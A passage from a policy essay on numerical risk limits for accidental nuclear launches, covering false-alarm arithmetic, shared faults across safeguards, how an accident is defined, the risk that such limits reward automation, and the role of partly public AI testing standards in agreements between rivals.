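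Officials would therefore have to calculate the risk from its parts. The United States had about seven false missile displays a year in 1979 and 1980. If three safeguards each miss one false alarm in 200 and fail independently, all three will miss the same alarm once in eight million. At seven false alarms a year, the yearly risk that one gets past all three is just under one in a million. But if a single fault also defeats all three in one alarm out of 100,000, the risk rises to about 71 in a million. The result depends almost entirely on the rate of such shared faults, which nobody has measured, and an official who wants the system approved has a reason to choose a low estimate.

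The definition of an accident would also matter. If a president orders a launch because he believes a false warning, the order is valid and the crews who carry it out have acted correctly. A limit that covered only unauthorized launches or those caused by technical faults would leave out the case that worried Odom and Blair most. The limit would also have to be paired with an "always" requirement, that weapons fire when properly ordered, since a government could otherwise meet the limit by making its weapons almost impossible to fire.

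A numerical limit could even favor full automation. If calculations showed that a machine made fewer mistakes than the officers it replaced, a government could remove the officers and still comply with the limit, though it would break the 2022 promises. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how reliable the calculations are, and there is too little evidence about nuclear warning to trust them much.

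The method is more useful inside a government than between governments. Engineers who must list every way a launch could go wrong may find a shared cable or a test message in the wrong format before it causes an alarm, even if their final figure is unreliable. Some of this work could be public. Perry World House points out that many AI testing standards are at least partly public because of the technology's civilian origins, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing classified programs. Rivals could then agree on which tests a warning system must pass, though each would still have to take the other's word for the results.
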